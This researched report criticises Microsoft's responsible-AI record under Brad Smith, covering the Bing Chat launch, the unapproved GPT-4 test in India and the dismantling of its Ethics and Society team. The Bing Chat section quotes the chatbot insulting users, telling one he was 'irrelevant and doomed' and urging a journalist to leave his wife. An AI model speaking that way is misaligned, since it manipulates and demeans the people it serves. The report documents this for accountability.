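# Criticism of Microsoft's responsible AI record under Brad Smith

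## What Brad Smith called for and what Microsoft had promised

Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, has argued since early 2023 that companies must build artificial intelligence responsibly and that governments must regulate it. Critics say Microsoft's conduct fell short of what he asked for, and they point to three episodes. In February 2023 the company launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine. In March 2023 it eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. In 2023 and 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained about the safety of Copilot Designer, the company's image generator for consumers.

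### Smith's job, and who decides on a launch

When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made Smith, a lawyer, president in September 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that he would also be chief legal officer and be responsible for privacy, security, accessibility, environmental sustainability and digital inclusion. The list did not include AI. The World Economic Forum's *Brad Smith*, a biography from that period, describes him as in charge of "corporate, external and legal affairs", the department that Microsoft calls CELA. A later biography, the UN Global Compact's *Brad Smith*, lists AI first among the issues on which he leads the company's work and represents it in public. By then, his legal and corporate affairs staff had grown from about 1,400 to about 2,000.

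The Office of Responsible AI, which writes and coordinates the company's AI rules, also came under Smith in 2023. Its head, Natasha Crampton, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that she reports to him. However, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the company's IT department applies the rules, says the Office "reports into" the board of directors. Both descriptions can be true, since an office may brief the board while its head answers to an executive.

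It is harder to show that Smith controls launches. He and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chair the Responsible AI Council, a body of senior managers, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) shows them still leading it. But Crampton described the business executives on the Council as the people "accountable for implementation". Under the company's rules, each product organisation picks reviewers through its own compliance process, and those reviewers give the approvals. Neither Crampton's post nor the IT department's account describes Smith as having personal power to approve or stop a product.

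Smith's side of the company has one means of control over products. Product teams must report "Sensitive Uses" to the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft currently defines these as uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. If such a use imposes extra quality requirements that the system cannot meet, the Office decides how to proceed.

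It seems fair to hold Smith accountable for the rules, for the office that reviews the hardest cases, and for what he told the public about both. The heads of the product divisions are primarily responsible for what they ship and when. Anyone who blames Smith for a particular launch needs to show that his office let the product through or that he misdescribed the safeguards.

### What a team had to do before release

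On 2 February 2023, days before Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, Smith described the company's safeguards in a blog post, *Meeting the AI moment*. In 2017 Microsoft had formed the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts who helped write the six AI principles it adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 it created the Office of Responsible AI and launched the first Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns the principles into requirements for engineers. Microsoft issued a second version in 2022.

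Most of that second version, released in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), sets out what a team must document, measure and submit to reviewers. Work begins with an Impact Assessment, a document on how the system could affect people, organisations and society. The team completes it early, usually while still defining the product, and needs the required approvals before development starts. The team must revise the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

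Before release, the team must then define what reliable and safe behaviour means for its system, set acceptable error rates, test the system against them and record the results. It must list the failures it can predict and, for each harmful one, either design it out or build a fallback. For failures that nobody predicted, it needs a rollback plan that estimates how long a complete withdrawal would take. If the system describes or depicts people, the team must also evaluate it for stereotyping and demeaning output. The Standard mentions red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output, only as a recommended method for this evaluation. The team must also publish the system's limitations, including uses it did not design or evaluate the system for, and update this documentation when it learns something new about safety.

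These requirements do not ban shipping a product with known faults. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If it misses the criteria for reliability and safety, the team has to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. A product that goes wrong after launch therefore does not prove that somebody broke the Standard, and compliance is a weaker assurance than Smith's phrase "responsible by design" suggests. Outsiders also have trouble checking compliance, because the Standard does not require Microsoft to publish the Impact Assessment itself.

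Microsoft could point to products that its reviews had changed. When it announced the Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its pre-release testing of speech recognition had not properly accounted for the different ways people speak. An academic study in March 2020 had found that such systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. The company also restricted access to Custom Neural Voice, a service that imitates a real person's voice, and began retiring face-analysis features that inferred emotion, gender and age. These were real concessions, but the speech and face corrections came after customers had the products.

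### The post of 2 February 2023

Smith's post is also the company's main public statement of how it prepared for the new generation of chatbots. Early in the summer of 2022, he wrote, a small group of senior leaders and responsible AI experts started using technology from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner since 2019. The technology was similar to what was later released as ChatGPT. The progress startled them because developments they had expected around 2033 were going to arrive in 2023.

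Early on, Microsoft had a multidisciplinary team work with OpenAI to examine how the technology behaved with no additional safeguards. Smith presented this as a way to learn the technology's limits before building a product on it. The team identified what he called "well-known risks". The model could produce content that perpetuated stereotypes and fabricate convincing but false answers. Researchers, policy experts and engineers then studied the potential harms, built tools to measure them and worked through successive mitigations. Smith said much of this work was unprecedented.

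Microsoft cannot defend Bing Chat by saying it had no chance to study the technology, because Smith, its president, said that a team had been doing so since the previous summer. His post gives little evidence of how well the team did that work. Smith named two risks as examples, both faults in what a model writes in a given answer, and gave no test results, error rates or thresholds for release. Crampton made a similar promise in an overview that Microsoft published early in 2023, saying that safeguards were "baked into the system being built, not bolted on at the end". Microsoft conceded in the same overview that its approach would not eliminate every risk.

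Smith also called the issues "too important to be left to technologists alone", though he thought nobody could address them without the technology companies. He observed that engineers had built the industry and that it now needed "people schooled in the humanities, social sciences" and people with more than the average share of common sense. That view is hard to reconcile with the elimination of the Ethics and Society team a month later. In May he again wrote that the frontier of technology called for great engineers working with professionals from across the liberal arts.

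Smith wrote that voluntary efforts by responsible companies would help prepare the way for new laws, but that "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily". This is the sentence critics can most easily use against Microsoft, because he plainly counted the company among the responsible ones. If Microsoft relaxed its own practices under competitive pressure, that description would be less credible, even though his argument for legislation would be stronger.

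Smith never promised to go slowly, however. In the same post, he urged the company to "do even more and move even faster" on responsibility. His second of three goals was American competitiveness, and he counted Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms keeping the country ahead.

### What he asked of governments

In *Governing AI* (2023), a report published on 25 May with a foreword by Smith, Microsoft turned the general call for law into five proposals. It urged governments to build on the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had just finished, to require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and to regulate applications, models and data centres separately, according to what each does. It also called for transparency, including access to AI resources for academics and nonprofits, and for partnerships between government and industry.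 Microsoft promised to publish its own annual transparency report and disclosed that it had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous eleven months.

The licensing proposal covered the most capable models. In *Governing AI*, the speech that launched the report in Washington, Smith said that a new agency should learn about a developer's testing before deployment and that the model should have to meet safety requirements to get its licence. Duties would continue afterwards: monitoring, reporting, and telling the government about problems as they arose. The model could run only in a data centre with its own licence. Smith saw less need for new law on applications, since a bank that discriminates in its lending breaks the law whether or not a machine made the decision. In the same speech, he described Microsoft's internal rules and said of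 them, "that's not enough".

Smith testified on 12 September 2023 before a Senate subcommittee whose leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed a licensing scheme. He endorsed licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, under an independent agency. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the printed record of the hearing. He argued that companies should likewise need a licence before releasing such a model or application. He thought licensing was indispensable for some high-risk cases but insufficient for the rest, so existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would need to learn to assess AI themselves. Hawley also pressed him about children's use of Bing Chat.

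His other comparison was with the circuit breaker that cuts the current in a house when something goes wrong. An AI system that ran the electrical grid or the water supply should have an equivalent. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony, broke the idea into four parts:

- Regulators would define which systems need a brake, starting with highly capable ones that act at least semi-autonomously on large networks and could do large-scale harm if they failed.
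- Developers would have to build in the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch the system off.
- The organisations using the system would test it periodically and prove that they could work the brake.
- The system would run only on licensed infrastructure, whose operator would have a second means of stopping it.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified alongside Smith, was sceptical of anything short of binding law. He called audits, assessments and ethical principles "half measures" that were necessary but too weak to counter the financial incentives. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right and that this was no time for half measures. His agreement was striking because Microsoft's internal system consists of assessments and principles.

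Smith's proposals would have covered the disputed products only in part. The safety brake would not have applied to Bing Chat or Copilot Designer, because neither runs infrastructure such as a power grid. A licence might have covered the model underneath Bing Chat, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold, which Smith left open. Existing law and his proposal that companies label AI-generated images were more relevant to Copilot Designer. Microsoft also had a commercial stake in the proposals, because it operated large data centres that would have needed licences. Smith raised that suspicion himself in May, saying that Microsoft fitted in "at every layer" but that startups and other companies would build models and applications too.

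### The standards these statements set

The Standard and the February post came before all three episodes, so all three can be judged against them. Smith made his licensing proposals after Microsoft had launched Bing Chat and eliminated the Ethics and Society team, so only the Copilot Designer dispute can show how the company behaved afterward. Within those limits, his statements and the company's rules give four things to check.

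- Assess harms before release. Microsoft should have tested each product for the kind of harm that later appeared, and acted on the result, before the public got it. In July 2023 it also joined the voluntary White House commitments, under which companies agreed to make sure products are safe before offering them to the public.
- Bring in many disciplines. The test here is whether people trained outside engineering kept a real part in product decisions. A headcount alone would not settle it.
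- Be open about known risks. The Standard obliges teams to publish limitations and to revise them as new information about safety comes in, so a warning from inside the company ought to show up in what users are told.
- Accept outside control. Smith asked for an independent agency with the power to withhold permission, and for a duty to tell the government about problems after release. No such law bound Microsoft in 2023, but nothing prevented it from reporting problems of its own accord.

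## The launch of Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, five days after Smith published his post on responsible AI. The chatbot answered questions by searching the web and reading the pages it found, and users could then continue the conversation. It ran partly on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft gave access to a limited number of people and called the release a preview. The first reviews were raves, according to CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the transcript of a 60 Minutes report for which Smith gave an interview.

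### Hostile replies and a limit on conversations

The mood changed in the second week, when users were getting replies they called "unhinged" and "rude", according to *Microsoft thinks its increasingly disturbing A.I. projects…* (Bove, 2023). When one tester pointed out a blatant mistake, the chatbot replied that the tester had "not been a good user". Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked with the chatbot for two hours, and the paper published the transcript on 16 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that he came away "deeply unsettled, even frightened".

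On the day the transcript appeared, Microsoft was still considering a cap on the length of conversations. It had introduced one by the following Tuesday, 21 February, when Jordi Ribas, the company's vice president for search and AI, discussed it in a blog post. The limit was five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, with each turn consisting of one user message and one reply. Ribas explained, in a passage quoted by Mollman (2023) in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model", making answers less accurate or giving them "a tone that we did not intend".

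A language model writes each reply by continuing the text in front of it, which includes the earlier part of the chat. Microsoft listed "recent conversational history from the chat" among the chatbot's sources of information, alongside web search results, in its April 2023 paper on the new Bing. Once a conversation has turned hostile or romantic, those lines become material for the next reply. This material grows as the conversation continues, while Microsoft's own instructions to the model stay the same length. The company later called the problem "conversational drift". A short session keeps the material from building up, and a new session starts without it.

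A Microsoft spokesperson told Bove that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The company also restricted some subjects, and the chatbot now politely refused to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

Both measures kept users away from the conditions in which the model behaved worst, but they did not fix the model itself. Ribas wrote that his team still had to work on inaccuracies and on "preventing offensive and harmful content". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* pointed out that ChatGPT was tame by comparison, so chat length cannot be the whole explanation.

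### The complaints from India

Some users had used Sydney months earlier. On 23 November 2022 a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "became rude" after he compared it with a robot called Sofia. When he warned that he might report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to him and he was "irrelevant and doomed". After he suggested sharing screenshots, it called him "delusional or paranoid".

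A second user joined the thread and said he had had access from the second week of December to the first week of January. One reply he posted ended with "You are human, and I am bot." The company's representative on the forum did not seem to know which product they meant. She asked whether it was "a Bing issue", according to the news outlet Semafor.

Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's screenshots and quotations were authentic. But they closely resemble what American users saw in February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

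Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first denied there had been any warning. He tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked a few complaints in its analysis. Microsoft's official statement said that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that what it learned had informed its work on the preview.

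That statement is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's correction. If Microsoft was learning from its Indian users, it should have noticed when they complained on its own website that the product was insulting them. Their posts show a gap in Microsoft's system for collecting complaints, which is a serious fault in a company that defends early release by saying it learns from users. However, a few forum posts are easy to miss in a large company, and they do not prove that anyone who approved the launch had read them.

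Semafor also criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had found there. Transparency is one of the company's six principles, and people who joined the preview had an interest in knowing that the chatbot had been abusive to earlier testers.

### OpenAI's advice to go slower

A more direct warning came to light in June 2023, when The Wall Street Journal reported on strains between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Lokmat Times' account of the story, OpenAI had warned about the risks of releasing a chatbot too early with an unfinished version of GPT-4. Digital Trends, in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, reported that OpenAI specifically flagged "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The Journal also described a disagreement over timing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT, which OpenAI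 released in November 2022, would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others thought Bing could benefit from watching how the public used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's warning is harder for Microsoft to explain away than the forum posts, because it came from the company that had built the model and described roughly the fault that appeared. But advising Microsoft to go slower is not the same as opposing any release, and Microsoft could argue that a limited preview was a way of going slower. OpenAI was also hardly a neutral adviser, since Bing Chat would compete with its own product. Digital Trends' suggestion that Microsoft ignored the advice goes a little beyond the reported facts, which show only that the launch went ahead and that the bizarre responses followed.

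### The Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal procedure for this kind of disagreement. Microsoft described it to the British government in October 2023 in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on levels of capability that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in a product. Teams from both companies document how they have identified, measured and reduced the risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate, and submit this to the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft then does its own review of the finished product and can add further safeguards.

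Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and presented them as a precaution taken "well ahead of regulation". It wrote that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. It also described "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing Chat before the preview. Some testers tried to break the system, and others used it normally to see what might go wrong.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, gave The New York Times a less flattering account, which NZ Herald reprinted. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

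Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor is puzzling because the October 2023 paper traced the board's processes back to 2021 without mentioning an earlier body. Perhaps the same procedure had gone by another name.

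The denial affected coverage of the claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published the same day as the Times story, called the Bing claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, noted Microsoft's denial, and warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed.

Microsoft then reversed itself and confirmed to the Times that the test in India had taken place without the board's approval, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's June 2024 newsletter *OpenAI #8*. Mowshowitz also quoted Roose, who had written the original story and called such a public retreat "very rare". Roose said that evidently not everyone at Microsoft had known, or had wanted to say, that the company had bypassed the board and used OpenAI's model.

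Some later accounts misdate Microsoft's confirmation of the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places it after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. The newsletter shows that Microsoft had confirmed the test almost two years earlier. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but the article's error about the confirmation makes it weak support for that claim.

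According to The New Yorker, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped Tasha McCauley, a board member, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said it was "kind of completely ignored". Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, also writes in a book that Altman failed to tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4, while The New Yorker called it "an early version of ChatGPT", but they are most likely describing the same test.

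This test was separate from the one that Microsoft dates to late 2020, which used older models and began before the joint board's processes existed, so it could have taken place without anyone breaking a rule. The complaints of November and December 2022 could have come from either test, since Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India at some point that year. When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, the company mentioned only the earlier models. If those models wrote the insults, Microsoft had known or could have known about the behaviour for some time before it put a more powerful model into the product. If GPT-4 wrote them, the company's statement left out the model responsible.

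Microsoft's confirmation establishes that the company tested the model on the public without an approval that its own procedure required. Critics sometimes suggest that it settles more, but it does not establish that the board heard about strange behaviour and let the wider release go ahead. Kokotajlo heard that part of his account from others. No one has produced evidence that Smith knew about the test when it happened.

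Even so, this is the most damaging part of the Bing Chat episode for Smith's wider argument. The joint board was Microsoft's closest equivalent to the licensing authority that he asked senators for in September 2023, and the company had bypassed it. Six weeks after he testified, Microsoft cited the board to the British government as an example of good practice, in a passage that does not mention the lapse. In June 2024 its spokesman denied that the lapse had happened.

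### What Marcus alleged and how Smith replied

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, was among the first to contrast the Indian complaints with Smith's promises. Marcus (2023) laid out a timeline in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages on Twitter. It published the Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, and users complained about Sydney that November. Smith presented Microsoft as the responsible AI company on 2 February 2023, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat within days. Marcus found it hard to believe that "The Responsible AI Company" had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through", pushing Google to abandon its caution.

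Marcus's timeline is essentially right, though it puts the launch a day early. The word "knew" is harder to support, because his evidence was a public forum and Parakhin's admission suggests that the responsible team had overlooked it. What was public at the time fits negligence better than concealment. The later reports about OpenAI's warning and the unapproved test give Marcus more support, because they concern what people inside the two companies told each other.

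Smith answered the criticism on 60 Minutes in early March 2023. He told the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, that his reaction to the reports had been "We better fix this right away". He said that nobody had anticipated the conversation, that engineers had fixed the problem within 24 hours, and that the launch had not come too soon.

When Stahl suggested that the chatbot seemed to have no guardrails, Smith replied that it had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting with "the kind of conversation that we did not anticipate". This is believable if taken narrowly. Two hours is a very long time to talk to a search engine, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Smith's own post had named stereotypes and false answers as the known risks, which did not cover a chatbot professing love.

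This explanation does not account for the whole problem. Gupta reported abuse after an unflattering comparison, and Bing Chat scolded another tester for correcting an error. Both are ordinary things for a user to do. Microsoft also had Tay to learn from, a failure that Scott called a catalyst for the company's later work. Microsoft says that its red teams had tried benign uses of Bing Chat before the preview, so either they did not find the hostility or they found it and the safeguards failed to prevent it.

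Smith said of the fault that "by the next evening, that was no longer possible". This fits the dates if he was counting from the publication of Roose's transcript. Microsoft was still weighing a cap on conversation length that day and had announced one by the following Tuesday. But users had been posting the chatbot's hostile replies earlier in the week, and the Indian complaints were almost three months old. The engineers responded quickly to a front-page story but not to the earlier reports of the fault. "Fix" also overstates what a limit on conversation length achieves. Stahl, who had tried the chatbot before and after the change, told Smith that it had been fun and no longer was. Smith expected it to become fun again and compared the process to slowing down for a hazard on the road, building guardrails and then speeding up.

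Whether Microsoft launched too soon is a matter of judgement. Smith argued that the benefits were very large, that the technology could be an "economic gamechanger", and that the United States was in a race with China. A better argument for Microsoft is that it released the product to a limited group first, watched what happened, and changed it before opening it to everyone. The Decoder, which was otherwise critical, conceded that society may benefit from large models only if it takes part in developing them.

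Microsoft had already run public tests in India and had not learned from the results, which weakens this argument. Capping turns is simple, so if the company had taken the complaints seriously, it could have opened the February preview with short sessions and lengthened them as it gained confidence. Instead it began with long ones. The criticism that Microsoft launched too soon therefore seems right, even though a limited preview was a reasonable way to launch. The cap did not solve the separate problem of inaccuracy. During filming, Bing told the CBS crew that 3% of the ice in Antarctic glaciers is penguin urine. The programme's checkers found that this was false because penguins do not urinate.

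In the same interview, Smith said that laws were the only way to avoid "a race to the bottom" and that he would probably support a regulator for digital technology. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant quoted by Semafor and one of the critics, had reached a similar view, calling it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law requires.

Smith's defence was about an unusual user, an adult journalist who kept prompting for two hours. At the hearing on 12 September 2023, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Smith about 13-year-olds using Bing Chat. His question bears on whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, because a reply that urges someone to distrust the people around them could do more harm to a child than to a newspaper columnist, and a cap on turns works the same way whatever the user's age. Under the Standard, a product's Impact Assessment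 should cover the effect on young users, but it is unpublished, so parents had to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

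## The end of the Ethics and Society team, October 2022 to March 2023

While Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat, it was breaking up its Ethics and Society team, which belonged to the AI organisation rather than to Smith's legal and policy department. The team peaked at roughly 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, a month after Smith had written that AI needed people educated in the humanities, managers told the remaining members in a video meeting that the company was eliminating the team. Schiffer and Newton (2023) broke the story in the newsletter Platformer with *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which drew on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting.

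### Turning principles into designs

The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped people apply them to particular products. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would look at the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team explained how they applied, and wrote new rules where the company had none.

The Responsible AI Standard tells product teams to list the failures they can predict, which requires imagining those failures before the product exists. To help with this, the Ethics and Society team designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, which designers used during development to picture and discuss the harms an AI product might cause. The team posted the game publicly as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". By 2022 the team had turned to the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's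 products.

Team members said they generally tried to support product development. But a team like this sometimes has to tell colleagues to slow down, and it documents risks in records that a court might later read. The members felt that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in their long-term thinking as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals.

### "It's evolving"

After the October reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, met the team to explain it. In a recording of the meeting, he said that the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that would follow, to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation.

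One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied, explaining that the pressures had not changed. When others asked about the team's future, he said that it was not going away but "evolving", and that product teams would take over some of the central group's work. Most members got other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team said there were too few of them to carry out their plans.

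Montgomery's assurance held for about five months. He may have been sincere in October, since the cut was part of a round of about 10,000 job losses that Fortune (2023) dates to January, and he may not have known the layoffs were coming.

The recording is the best evidence critics have, because in it Montgomery, a senior manager, told the people affected at the time that the reason was speed. But he did not say that the team was in the way, and moving ethics specialists into groups that are about to release products could be a sensible response to a tight schedule. He also named Scott and Nadella, not Smith. Scott's part is still awkward for Microsoft, because he shared oversight of the safeguards with Smith as co-chair of the Responsible AI Council and, by Montgomery's account, was also a source of the pressure to ship.

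### The memo on Bing Image Creator

The team's work on Bing Image Creator shows both its abilities and the limits of its influence. The tool uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo on the tool's risks, the team reported that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could copy an artist's style this way, which threatened the artist's livelihood.

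The team also wrote in the memo that few artists had likely agreed to let their work train such systems and that many likely did not know it could happen. OpenAI had changed its terms of service to give users full ownership of the images they created. The team wrote that if the generator reproduced an existing work, it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that the user fully owned the result. The team also warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand.

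The team's suggestions included two specific remedies:

- Block prompts that contain the names of living artists.
- Build a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work for sale when someone searched for that artist's name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither and released the tool in a few test countries anyway, the same month as the reorganisation. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible AI team.

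Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. But its reply, as reported, did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they dealt with the copying of artists. The company could reasonably have put off a marketplace, which would have been a new business. Blocking artists' names is a much smaller job, so its absence is harder to explain. The Standard did not clearly require such blocking, though, because a system that imitates an artist on request is arguably working as designed rather than failing. The team said it existed to fill this kind of gap in the rules.

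Other companies soon faced the same problem. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images. A month later the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that it would develop image models with Getty's library. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing where Smith testified, NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, said that people who supplied the original pictures would earn money when customers used the model. These events suggest that the team had spotted a real dispute early and that paying artists was commercially possible, though they don't prove that Microsoft did anything unlawful.

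Nothing in the employees' account suggests that the team could stop a launch. It tested the product, warned of a harm and proposed solutions, and others then decided what to do. If that was typical, the team Microsoft disbanded in March 2023 had only an advisory role. The final cut would then look less drastic than it seemed from the headlines, but the company's earlier treatment of the team would look worse.

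### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft said it was investing more in responsible AI. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that over six years the company had increased the number of people in product teams "dedicated to ensuring we adhere to our AI principles". It had also expanded the Office of Responsible AI, which continued to review sensitive uses. Even Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on these issues after the cut.

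Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office, defended the closure more fully in her post for Microsoft on 1 May 2023. She wrote that in 2022 the company had made new investments in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams. It then wound down the rest of Ethics and Society, a "hard decision" that affected seven people. She argued that "a single team or a single discipline" could not have met the company's objectives. Microsoft instead copied its arrangements for privacy, security and accessibility, with a senior leader responsible in each core business group and a network of "champions" among the staff.

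This is a serious argument, because seven people cannot sit in on every design decision at a company of Microsoft's size, and a specialist inside a design team will hear about a new feature sooner than one outside it. If the former members went on doing similar work in their new jobs, the loss was smaller than the drop from 30 to seven suggests. But Crampton did not say how many had moved or whether anyone had to listen to them.

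Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, saw merit in both arrangements. She told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft some years earlier, it had spread ethical principles across the organisation, and that she believed it wanted to be "on the right side this time". But she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team. An obvious reason is that a specialist inside a product team is likely to answer to the manager who has to meet the release date, while someone outside has less to lose by objecting. Duri Long, who studies how people interact with AI at Northwestern University, was more worried about the timing. She pointed out in Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* that Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and other services while people were still learning how it affected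 society.

Microsoft's public explanations came from spokespeople and Crampton. None of these accounts quotes Smith on the cut, so his view of it is unclear. In a statement quoted by Nguyen (2024), he and Crampton promised to share the company's practices with the public "as they evolve". The statement was about Microsoft's first transparency report, which contained a new staffing figure.

### What the staffing figures show

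According to Crampton's post, nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. Microsoft repeated the total later that month in *Governing AI*. In its 2024 report, Microsoft said the number had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400. People Matters' *Microsoft goes all-in on responsible AI, team now exceeds 400 people* reported that more than half of them now worked on responsible AI full time, and that the growth came from both hiring and reassigning existing staff.

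A 16.6% rise from 350 people adds about 58. Half of the new total is just over 200, so the full-time group grew by more than 70. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, some of the new full-time staff must already have been in the total. Moving them to full-time work is still an increase in effort, though not the same as hiring 70 new specialists.

By 2026 Microsoft's reporting emphasized reviews more than staff. In its account of staff and governance, the company's latest transparency report describes a Council of corporate vice presidents that meets quarterly, leaders in each division and champions in the product groups, but gives no total headcount. The report counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. This brings the total number of sensitive-use reviews since 2019 to over 1,900,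 about three times the figure Microsoft gave in May 2023. The company also says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

Microsoft lost seven specialists but within a year had added several times as many people to its wider responsible AI effort, so the claim that it gave up on responsible AI in March 2023 is wrong. But the totals do not show whether any of those people could delay a release. Crampton's 350 included people in sales as well as in policy, engineering and research, and one person whose approval a product needs has more power over its launch date than 400 advisers. The totals also don't show how many staff had trained outside engineering, which matters for judging Microsoft against Smith's own statements. Review counts are similarly limited because a product that passes unchanged counts the same as one that reviewers hold back for six months. A list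 of delayed or rejected releases, with reasons, would be much better evidence.

### Whether voluntary ethics gives way to money

Reid Blackman, the ethics consultant who had criticised the Bing launch, thought Microsoft's good reputation made its conduct more telling. He told CNN (Wolf, 2023) that the company had historically been one of the biggest supporters of AI ethics, with senior executives involved in its programme. But he thought it had released Bing Chat far too quickly and flouted five of its six principles, because it saw a chance to take market share from Google. He concluded that businesses "can't self-regulate" when enough money is at stake.

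In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to the Senate that September, Woodrow Hartzog (2023) argued more generally that companies readily promise to avoid practices outside their business model but stay silent about the dubious tools that make them money. He argued that principles fall short when nobody can hold a company to them or when its ethics boards have no power over decisions. As evidence that many companies had already abandoned their commitments, he cited a Washington Post article about tech firms laying off their ethicists.

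Blackman was talking about Bing, and Hartzog about the industry, so neither had tested his argument on this team in detail. Still, much of what happened to the team fits their arguments. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer, and it had put $11 billion into OpenAI. The team shrank as those stakes rose, and Montgomery gave the pressure for speed as the reason. Saving seven salaries can hardly have mattered much next to such sums, so if ethics work was a burden to Microsoft here, it was because the work took time.

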